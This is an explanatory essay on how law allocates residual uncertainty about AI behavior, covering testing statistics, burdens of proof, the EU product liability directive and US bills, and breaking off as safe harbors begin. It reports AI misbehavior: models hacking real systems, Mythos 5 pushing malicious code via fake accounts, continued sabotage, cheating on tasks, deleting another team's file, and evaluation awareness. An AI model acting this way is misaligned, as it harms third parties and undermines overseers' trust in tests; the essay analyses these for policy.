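# Legal devices for allocating residual uncertainty about AI system behavior

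## What testing cannot settle about an AI system, and why the law must decide anyway

Developers test AI systems before release, and outside bodies test many of them again, but no amount of testing establishes for certain how a system will behave in use. A system's residual uncertainty is what remains unknown about its behavior after all reasonable testing. Courts and regulators have to make decisions despite this uncertainty. A judge hearing a lawsuit must award or refuse damages, and an agency reviewing an application must let the system operate or keep it off the market.

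Lawyers faced the same difficulty with medicines and nuclear power long before AI. Six of the devices they use to handle it now appear in laws and proposals about AI: rebuttable presumptions, safe harbors for documented testing, provisional approval, duties to monitor, strict liability and mandatory insurance. Provisional approval and monitoring can reduce the uncertainty over time, but the devices mainly determine who bears it while it lasts. That may be the developer (the company that trains a model or substantially modifies it), the deployer (the person or company that puts the system to use) or whoever the system injures.

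### Why tests leave uncertainty

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, may handle millions of tasks a year, but testers watch it handle a sample of only a few hundred or a few thousand. They will most likely never see a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand tasks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search found four. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of these but missed the batch that contained the fourth. All four came from security exercises built by a single partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Four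 in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that figure is of little use to a deployer because the failures all occurred in one unusual setting that most of the transcripts did not involve.

Test conditions also differ from ordinary use, sometimes on purpose. In its cyberattack tests of July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do. It also gave them open internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Results from such a test may overstate the danger of the commercial product, which has its filters on. Tests with short, tidy tasks are more likely to understate the danger.

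A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is known as evaluation awareness. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine cleaner during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish a test from real work without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, warned that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

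UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models. The testers put each model to work as a research agent inside an imaginary AI company, across 297 scenarios, and found no case of a model starting sabotage on its own. When they placed the models in the middle of a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when asked. AISI wrote that finding no self-started sabotage was "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work" in the real world. Most of what courts and regulators will see from AI testers will be hedged findings like this one, which are conclusions stated together with their reservations.

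### The rule of three

How much uncertainty remains after a clean test can be partly calculated. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful act. Its deployer plans to give it a million tasks a year, and each harmful act would cost somebody $50,000.

Suppose the agent acts harmfully with the same probability *p* on every task, whatever happened on the others. The chance that one task goes cleanly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* tasks in a row go cleanly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the rate, the less believable a clean run becomes. Statisticians by convention reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot reject solves

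(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean tasks, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.1%. An agent that did harm once in every thousand tasks would still pass the test about one time in twenty. At a million tasks a year, that rate means 1,000 harmful acts and $50 million in losses. The true rate may be lower, even zero, but the test cannot reliably distinguish a harmless agent from a slightly harmful one. An agent that did harm once in every ten thousand tasks would pass about three times in four and commit about 100 harmful acts a year. To lower the upper limit to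 one harmful act a year, testers would need three million clean tasks, equal to three years of the agent's workload.

All of this rests on two assumptions. The trials must be independent of one another, and the use must resemble the test.

The first assumption is less likely to hold when testers reuse material. If they made the 3,000 tasks by running 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario largely determines what the agent does, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 3,000. The upper limit is then about 3%, or 30,000 harmful acts a year.

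Evaluation awareness violates the second assumption. Suppose the agent recognizes nine test tasks in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 tasks are then evidence of how it behaves in real work, so the limit rises to 1%, or 10,000 harmful acts and $500 million a year. If it recognizes every test, the results set no limit, and adding more tests of the same kind does not help. The results are also less independent, since thousands of clean ones may all have occurred because the agent recognized that it was being tested.

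The calculation also holds only if the testers notice every harmful act. If they catch only half, the limit doubles. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures on how often agents cheat in tests count what its review tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". And the rule covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to test for. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that the possible harms of AI, their probability and their severity are all incompletely known, and that even sophisticated advance assessment cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use.

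### Three findings from 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI tested several models on a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which the player has to retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* states that in ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of those ten among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

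*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this was a freak event. The researchers built 100 simulated security challenges, ran eight models through each one two to five times, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why models sometimes held back.

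| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
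| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A developer would want to cite the two zeros at the bottom in court. By the rule of three, 0 of 300 is consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and 0 of 500 with up to 0.6%. Since each model was tested on the same 100 scenarios several times, the upper limit for both may be closer to 3%. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is one run out of 300, so its result differs from Opus 5.5's by a single run. GPT-5.5's zero is also weaker evidence because that model mostly refrained when an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

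Opus 5.5 reasoned more about scope and harm, but evaluation awareness makes this hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits) in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it far more often. The newer models' attack rates may therefore be too low, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently credit the drop to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. GPT-6 Astra's figure in the same table may be too high, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats everything as fake may do things it would not do to real people.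 Nobody can yet say how far off these figures may be.

Questioning the model does not settle how it will behave either. In a reconstruction of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's working notes, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model then mostly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in all 25 runs with the full set of clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 was the extreme case, but five of the six other models in that comparison also often attacked after giving the right answer.

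Two models can behave similarly across a broad set of tests and differ widely in the one use that a court has to consider. Before the incident, Anthropic had published behavioral test results that it judged "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" for Mythos 5, and better than those of most earlier Claude models. It added that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". This was a candid and fair warning, but it did not indicate that in one particular kind of task Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. (Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true figure may be higher.)

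Averages can also hide how a system behaves in a particular use. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The leading model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gives the example of an agent that was assigned to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using. Differences this large surely matter to a deployer choosing between models, but each figure is a mean over 25 scenarios. A model could average 0.8% by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second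 case, a deployer whose business resembles that one scenario would face cheating in about 20% of runs.

### Two ways to be wrong

Testers can publish a result with all its caveats, including that the system may have recognized it was being tested, but a court cannot attach such a caveat to an order to pay damages. Judges have some flexibility in setting the size of an award or the terms of an injunction, but they must eventually find for one side. Regulators cannot avoid the decision by doing nothing, because inaction keeps a product off the market if it needs approval and leaves it in use if it does not.

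So a decision-maker can err by permitting a system that turns out to be harmful or by blocking one that would have done no harm. In the running example, the first error costs up to $50 million a year. The second costs the value of the agent's work, say $20 a task, or $20 million a year. Permitting the agent then benefits society as a whole only if the rate of harmful acts is below $20 divided by $50,000, which is 0.04%. That break-even rate falls within the range the clean test leaves open, zero to 0.1%, so even a regulator who understands the test report perfectly does not know which decision is right.

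A wrongly permitted system has identifiable victims, who can sue and talk to newspapers. The people who would have gained from a wrongly blocked one seldom learn what they missed. Officials who fear blame may therefore lean toward refusal. Where no approval is required, the bias is toward permission, because a system is already earning money before anybody in government looks at it. A system in use also produces evidence about its behavior every day, though at the risk of the people around it. Because a blocked system produces no such evidence, a mistaken refusal can stand for years.

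Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Developers have already had to make decisions without conclusive data. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards even though their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

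### Liability and the burdens of proof

The law of liability decides who pays once harm has happened. Its ordinary rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and would stop every harmful act by the agent. By Hand's formula, the deployer should buy it if the agent would otherwise commit more than 200 harmful acts a year, a rate of 0.02%. Applying the formula requires the probability of harm, but the test gives only an upper limit on it. In practice judges look at what a company knew and did, and 3,000 test tasks without a harmful act are decent evidence of care. If the court accepts that evidence as enough, the company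 does not pay, and the person harmed bears the loss.

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how much care it took. The injured person still has to show that the system caused the harm, but the court does not have to decide whether 3,000 tests were enough.

Product liability, the responsibility of manufacturers and sellers for injuries from defective products, falls between negligence and strict liability. Lawyers usually class it as strict because a claimant need not show that the maker was careless, but the claimant must still show a defect. When the complaint is about a product's design, many American courts weigh its risks against the cost of a safer alternative, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. It is not obvious whether an agent that does harm once in a thousand tasks is defective or just imperfect, as all products are. Tran argues more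 generally that opaque systems, which many companies build and run together, undermine the law's assumptions that causes can be traced, carelessness proved and defects identified, and that the resulting gaps in the evidence systematically hurt claimants.

Each of these rules places a burden of proof on someone, which lawyers divide into two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most civil cases the claimant starts with both burdens and has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

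Suppose a court has to find whether the agent's rate of harmful acts is above the break-even point of 0.04%. If the judge treats all 3,000 clean tasks as informative and starts out regarding every possible rate as equally likely, the probability that the rate is above that point is about 30%. The developer wins, whichever side bears the burden. Now an expert testifies that the agent recognized nine tests in ten, which leaves 300 informative tasks. The same calculation then gives about 89%, and the developer loses. But that second figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, under which a rate of 50% was as likely as a rate of zero. A judge who began with a favorable enough view of AI agents would reach the opposite result from the same evidence. When the evidence is this thin, the outcome depends on the starting point, and in court the burden of persuasion serves as the starting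 point.

Legislators and judges cannot supply the missing fact about the agent, but they can decide who must prove what, who pays for harm, and who may revisit the decision later. A rebuttable presumption allocates the burden of proof. Once a party proves one fact, the court treats another as true unless the other side disproves it. Safe harbors and strict liability determine who pays. A safe harbor frees a developer from some or all liability if it met stated conditions, such as documented testing, and leaves that part of the loss with the victim. Strict liability usually makes the company pay, and mandatory insurance ensures that the company or its insurer has the money to do so. Provisional approval lets a regulator permit the agent for now, within limits, and withdraw the permission later. It works together with duties to monitor and report, since a regulator who reviews the agent after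 a year needs to know what it has done in that time.

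## Rebuttable presumptions: deciding who must prove what

Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party proves one fact (the basic fact), the court treats a second fact (the presumed fact) as true. The standard American example is the mailed letter. Somebody who proves that they addressed, stamped and posted a letter does not also have to prove that it arrived. The presumption is rebuttable because the addressee may still show that the letter never arrived.

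The party relying on a presumption first proves the basic fact with ordinary evidence. The opponent can then dispute either the basic fact or the presumed one. For example, if a properly mailed letter is presumed to have been received, the opponent could show that the envelope had no stamp or that the mailbox burned down that night. If the opponent disputes neither fact, the presumed fact stands.

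Some presumptions rest on probability. For example, a posted letter is presumed to have arrived because most do. Lawmakers create others because one side holds the evidence, or because they prefer one kind of mistake to the other. Most presumptions in AI laws and bills have little to do with probability, because nobody has good statistics on how often an AI agent that injures someone is defective.

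### How much the opponent must prove

Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the default for civil cases in federal courts, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The opponent has to bring enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the presumed fact untrue. Once the opponent does so, the presumption disappears, which is why lawyers call it a "bursting bubble" presumption. The jury may still draw its own conclusions from the basic fact, and the burden of persuasion remains with the party who had it at the start.

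A stronger type of presumption shifts the burden of persuasion as well, so the opponent must convince the court that the presumed fact is false. When a claim arises under state law, as most American injury claims do, Rule 302 requires federal courts to give a presumption the effect it has under state law. A state legislature can therefore choose the stronger type and have it apply in both state and federal courts.

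Suppose someone sues the developer of an AI agent and proves a basic fact from which the law presumes that the agent is defective. The table shows who wins under the ordinary civil standard, depending on the evidence about the defect itself. In the last three rows, the developer has offered evidence, and the percentages reflect all the evidence, including the basic fact.

| Evidence on the defect | No presumption | Production shifted | Persuasion shifted |
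|---|---|---|---|
| None from either side | Developer wins | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| Defect 40% likely | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| Evenly balanced | Developer wins | Developer wins | Claimant wins |
| Defect 60% likely | Claimant wins | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |

A presumption changes who wins only when evidence is missing or tied. Exact ties are rare, but a judge may be unable to decide even when the evidence is not exactly tied. In the example of the agent with 3,000 clean test tasks, the probability that its rate of harm was too high was 30% or 89%, depending on whether the agent had recognized most of the tests. A judge who cannot decide which figure is right is not persuaded either way, so the party with the burden of persuasion loses.

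A bursting-bubble presumption is weak against AI developers because they nearly always have some evidence to offer. If a reasonable jury could believe a report of 3,000 tasks without misbehavior, the report would probably end the presumption, even if the parties disputed how many of the tasks the agent recognized as tests. The presumption would have helped the claimant only by making the developer produce the report.

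Rhode Island bill H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), sets out the stronger type in unusual detail. Four representatives introduced it on February 27, 2026, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee. As introduced, it would make developers liable for some injuries no matter how careful they had been. Subsection (c) covers wrongs that depend on a state of mind, such as fraud, which requires that the speaker knew a statement was false. Nobody knows how to prove what an AI system knew or intended, or whether it can know or intend anything.

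To establish the basic fact in subsection (c), the claimant must therefore show that a person who acted as the system did, in similar circumstances, would more likely than not have had the relevant state of mind. The court then presumes that the system had that state of mind, and the developer may not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states. If the developer offers evidence against the presumption, the judge must tell the jury to find that the system had the state of mind unless the evidence persuades them that it did not. A judge sitting without a jury applies the same test.

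Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts in the UK AISI test show how this might work. A person who created such accounts to pressure a software maintainer would normally intend to deceive. The developer could respond with the model's written reasoning, if it showed that the model believed the maintainer was fictional. The developer could also contest the basic fact that triggers the presumption. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. A person with the same instructions might have attacked without meaning to harm anyone real, in which case the presumption would not arise.

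### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

The usual economic argument for shifting the burden of proof concerns the cost of evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, observe that a party who bears the burden will pay for evidence only if it is favorable. A claimant who knows that the evidence would show the product to be sound has no reason to collect it, and drops the claim.

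Let *q* be the share of claims in which the product really is defective, *C* the claimant's cost of proving a defect and *D* the developer's cost of proving there is none. With the burden on claimants, they pay for evidence only in the sound claims, so the average cost per claim is *qC*. With the burden on developers, the average cost is (1 − *q*)*D*. Putting the burden on developers is cheaper when

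(1 − *q*)*D* < *qC*, or *q* > *D*/(*C* + *D*).

Suppose a claimant would have to spend $200,000 on experts to find out why an agent failed, while the developer could find out from its own logs and test records for $20,000. It is then cheaper for developers to bear the burden of proof if more than 20/220, or about 9%, of claims are sound. That gap in costs is plausible for AI because the developer has the model, the training records and the engineers.

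Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the choice of rule should also depend on how it changes behavior before anybody sues. Making liability easier to prove deters more harmful conduct, but it also discourages some harmless conduct because careful companies will lose some cases too. The best threshold of proof depends on the size of both effects and may be far from 50%. By that reasoning, a court should require less proof when a product can do great damage and little of value would be lost by discouraging it. For AI agents, both the potential damage and the value that would be lost are in dispute, so lawmakers can take a method from Kaplow's argument but not a specific threshold.

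### The EU's product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. Its definition of a product includes software, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirm that this covers AI systems. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. A family may therefore have a claim if an AI agent deletes its photos, but a company that loses files the same way does not. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work.

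Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document, and can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. A defendant who needs evidence from the claimant can ask for disclosure too.

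Article 10 then lists what leads a court to presume the rest.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
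| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumption for failing to disclose closely follows the economic argument, since the party with easy access to the evidence loses by withholding it. States differ on how far disclosure goes. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) compares the drafts of Denmark and Finland. Danish courts could order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents. Finnish courts could only decide how a defendant presents evidence that already exists, and could not enforce disclosure with fines. A Finnish defendant who refuses to disclose would still face the presumption of defect, which may cost more than a fine.

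The presumption for breaking a safety rule ties liability to regulation. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. Claimants can rely only on requirements that already apply. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, a recent package of amendments delayed a core part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

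The recitals illustrate obvious malfunction with a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that deletes a family's photos after being asked to sort them looks similar. Under the presumption, the court can decide whether this deletion was a malfunction without estimating how often the agent deletes photos. The developer could still try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the public does not expect such agents to be free of errors. That argument is stronger for a wrong answer in a chat than for an irreversible deletion. A subtler failure, such as bad medical advice that sounds reasonable, may not be an obvious malfunction at all.

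Claimants in those cases will turn to the provision on excessive difficulties. Judges decide case by case whether proof is too difficult. The recitals name machine learning among the technologies that can make it so, and they mention a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove it or explain which features of the system cause the difficulty. The defendant may dispute the claimant's argument. Developers of most large language models will find it hard to argue that an ordinary claimant could have worked out why the model behaved as it did, since the developers often do not know either.

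Boston Scientific, a 2015 case about pacemakers, could also matter for AI. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed significantly more often than normal, without proof that the particular device was faulty. The directive's recitals adopt a similar idea for products from the same production series. Copies of one version of a model are even more alike than pacemakers, so a single finding of defect could help every later claimant. But deployers give their copies different instructions and tools, and a developer would argue that these caused the failure.

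### What "likely" means

Neither the articles nor the recitals assign a numerical probability to "likely". The most natural reading is "more likely than not", but the provision's effect would then differ greatly between countries. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who shows that a defect is more likely than not has proved it without any presumption. German courts normally require a degree of conviction that silences doubt without excluding it entirely, so the presumption would greatly reduce what a claimant there has to prove.

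A court could instead read "likely" as a serious possibility somewhat below 50%. The provision would then help claimants everywhere, but a claimant could win even if the evidence slightly favored the developer. The recitals fit the first reading better. They contrast the lower requirement with national standards that often call for "a high degree of probability", and they say it should avoid reversing the burden of proof. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case will probably take years to get there.

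Article 10 also does not specify how convincing a rebuttal must be, though it gives the defendant a right to rebut every presumption. German civil procedure generally requires the opponent of a statutory presumption to prove the opposite to the full standard of proof. If German judges apply that rule here, a claimant who shows that a defect is 55% likely will win unless the developer can prove to near certainty that the product is sound. That is hard to distinguish from reversing the burden of proof. The developer would do better to challenge the 55% figure, because the presumption arises only if a defect is likely.

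### Which countries have adopted it

EU states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists three that had done so: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

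Germany has since joined the first three. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the Bundestag passed its law on October 8 and that the official gazette published it on October 27. The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, five days before the deadline. When Reed Smith wrote, the Netherlands and Slovakia were also on course to adopt their laws in the autumn.

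A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants have to sue under the old national law, although judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. AI models released earlier may soon be covered too, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification was a software update.

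Reed Smith notes that Finland's and Sweden's draft laws use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumption easier to invoke there. The directive generally forbids states to set stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so a developer sued in either country could argue that the national wording is unlawful.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

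In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have applied to deployers as well as developers, and to kinds of loss that the product liability directive leaves out, wherever national law compensated them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The proposal's main device was a presumption about causation. Suppose a deployer neglects a legal duty to have a person supervise an agent, and the agent then harms someone. The victim can prove the neglect and the harm, but can hardly prove that a supervisor would have changed the agent's behavior. Under the proposal, the claimant had to show that the defendant was at fault, typically by breaching a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the system's output (or its failure to produce one) caused the damage. If the fault was also reasonably likely to have influenced the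 output, the court would presume that it had.

For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise needed to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption in either case.

Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the proposal on October 22, 2026. As Stanciuc reports, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. The product liability directive may not cover damage a model does before its release. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in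 the AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Kokalari's reply does not fully address the point, because the AI Act sets safety duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. A better argument for waiting is that the product liability directive is only now starting to apply, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap is. In the interview program *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies build and run a system together. A presumption of causation would help most in such cases. The Parliament can ask for a new proposal, but only the Commission can make one.

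### Presumptions in the developer's favor

Some American bills contain presumptions that help the defendant. Maryland's HB 712, the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee on February 2, 2026. Section 3-2703(F) of the bill as introduced presumes that an AI product is neither dangerous nor defective if its developer did all of the following:

- tested, evaluated and audited it in line with industry best practices, and documented this
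- mitigated foreseeable risks "to the extent possible"
- disclosed those risks and the mitigations to deployers and consumers
- considered and mitigated the risks to minors, if minors are likely to use it

A deployer gets the same presumption by adopting and following a reasonable risk management policy.

Vermont's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), has much the same list of conditions but grants the presumption "if, and only if" the developer meets all of them. It adds to the list a data sheet, available to the state's attorney general on request, covering the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The developer would also have to put that information prominently in the product's terms and conditions. Like the Maryland text, this is the bill as introduced.

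It is unclear what either presumption would achieve. Both bills already require the claimant to prove a design defect by a preponderance of the evidence. The claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that it knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative design existed. Even without a presumption, the developer wins under such a rule if evidence is missing or tied, as the first column of the table above shows. A presumption that the product is sound leaves every entry in that column unchanged.

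The presumption could still have some effect. A jury may be impressed when a judge says that the law presumes the product safe. American courts also sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, and a judge might hold that the presumption rules this out unless the claimant has further evidence. Companies might also document their tests better in the hope of benefiting from the presumption, even if it never decides a case. A legislature that wanted a stronger effect could require clear and convincing evidence in rebuttal, which neither bill does, or restrict what counts as a rebuttal. Texas took the second approach in 2003 for products that comply with mandatory federal safety standards. A claimant there can rebut the presumption only by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.

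The basic facts also pose a problem for developers, because showing that they mitigated every foreseeable risk "to the extent possible" would mean proving nearly everything that would come up at a trial about reasonable care anyway. The testing condition is easier to meet, but it covers only whether the developer tested the product, not what the tests found or whether the model recognized them as tests. "Industry best practices" would also let developers influence the standard courts judge them by.

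Both bills appear to have a drafting error in what they require the claimant to prove. One requirement is that the developer *accounted for* intended and foreseeable unintended uses. Read literally, this would make the victim of a careless developer prove that the developer had been careful on this point.

The EU AI Act contains a presumption of a different kind. A high-risk system that follows a harmonized standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. This shifts some of the burden of proof away from the developer, who must demonstrate conformity before selling the system. However, the standards ran late, and the Commission cited the delay as a reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules.

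Conformity does not settle a claim for damages. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned stone filling that had damaged a building in Dublin. The Court of Justice held that a similar presumption for construction products did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was fit for its purpose under a sales contract. Under the product liability directive, safety requirements are one of several circumstances that a judge considers. A developer that complies with the AI Act avoids the presumption of defect that applies when a product breaks a safety rule, but the claimant can still prove a defect or rely on another presumption.

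Colorado's 2024 AI act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In an enforcement action, a company that had carried out the duties listed in the act, such as documentation and impact assessments, would be rebuttably presumed to have taken reasonable care. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, so the presumption could not apply to any case for two years after its adoption.

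### When neither side can know

Hay and Spier assume that the evidence exists and that one side can produce it, which is only sometimes true for AI systems. Suppose the law presumes that the agent in the running example is defective, meaning that its rate of harmful acts is above the break-even point of 0.04%, and the developer has to persuade the court otherwise. If the judge again starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then after *n* clean tasks the probability that the rate is too high is (1 − 0.0004)^(*n* + 1), which falls below one half at about 1,730 tasks.

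The developer's 3,000 clean tasks are then enough to rebut the presumption. If the agent recognized nine tests in ten, the developer needs about 17,300 tasks, which is expensive but possible. In both cases the burden works as the economists intend, by making the party with access to the system produce evidence about it. If the agent recognized every test, no number of tasks can provide the evidence needed, so the developer loses under the presumption, whereas the claimant would lose under the ordinary rule.

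Losing such cases may still do some good, because a developer that expects to lose has a reason to look for tests that models cannot recognize and to keep better logs, so that it has evidence next time. If developers cannot find such tests, they cannot rebut the presumption of defect, and it amounts to strict liability with the added expense of a trial about the defect. Even then, a developer pays only for harm that its own agent did, so making the agent safer still lowers its costs.

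A presumption of causation that nobody can rebut is harder to defend. It can make a developer pay for losses that had some other cause and that a safer agent would not have prevented. The Court of Justice faced this problem in 2017, in a case about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after receiving a hepatitis B vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, national courts could rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions to find both a defect and causation without scientific consensus. The claimants relied on facts such as the short time between vaccination and illness and the absence of the disease in the man's family. But the Court did not allow a rule under which certain predetermined facts would always prove causation.

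The directive has a similar effect because it requires a causal link to be likely, so the claimant needs some evidence from the particular case. Logs showing that the agent opened the family's photo folder minutes before the photos vanished would probably be enough. If nobody kept logs, the loss may be the family's only evidence. If the law required the product to keep logs and it could not, the court will presume a defect, but the family still has to connect the agent to the missing photos.

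## Safe harbors for documented testing in good faith

A developer that tests its own agent and finds a danger creates evidence against itself that would not exist if it had skipped the test. In an American lawsuit, the claimant's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, and a report showing that engineers knew of the danger helps prove carelessness. It may also lead a jury to add punitive damages, which punish conduct worse than carelessness.

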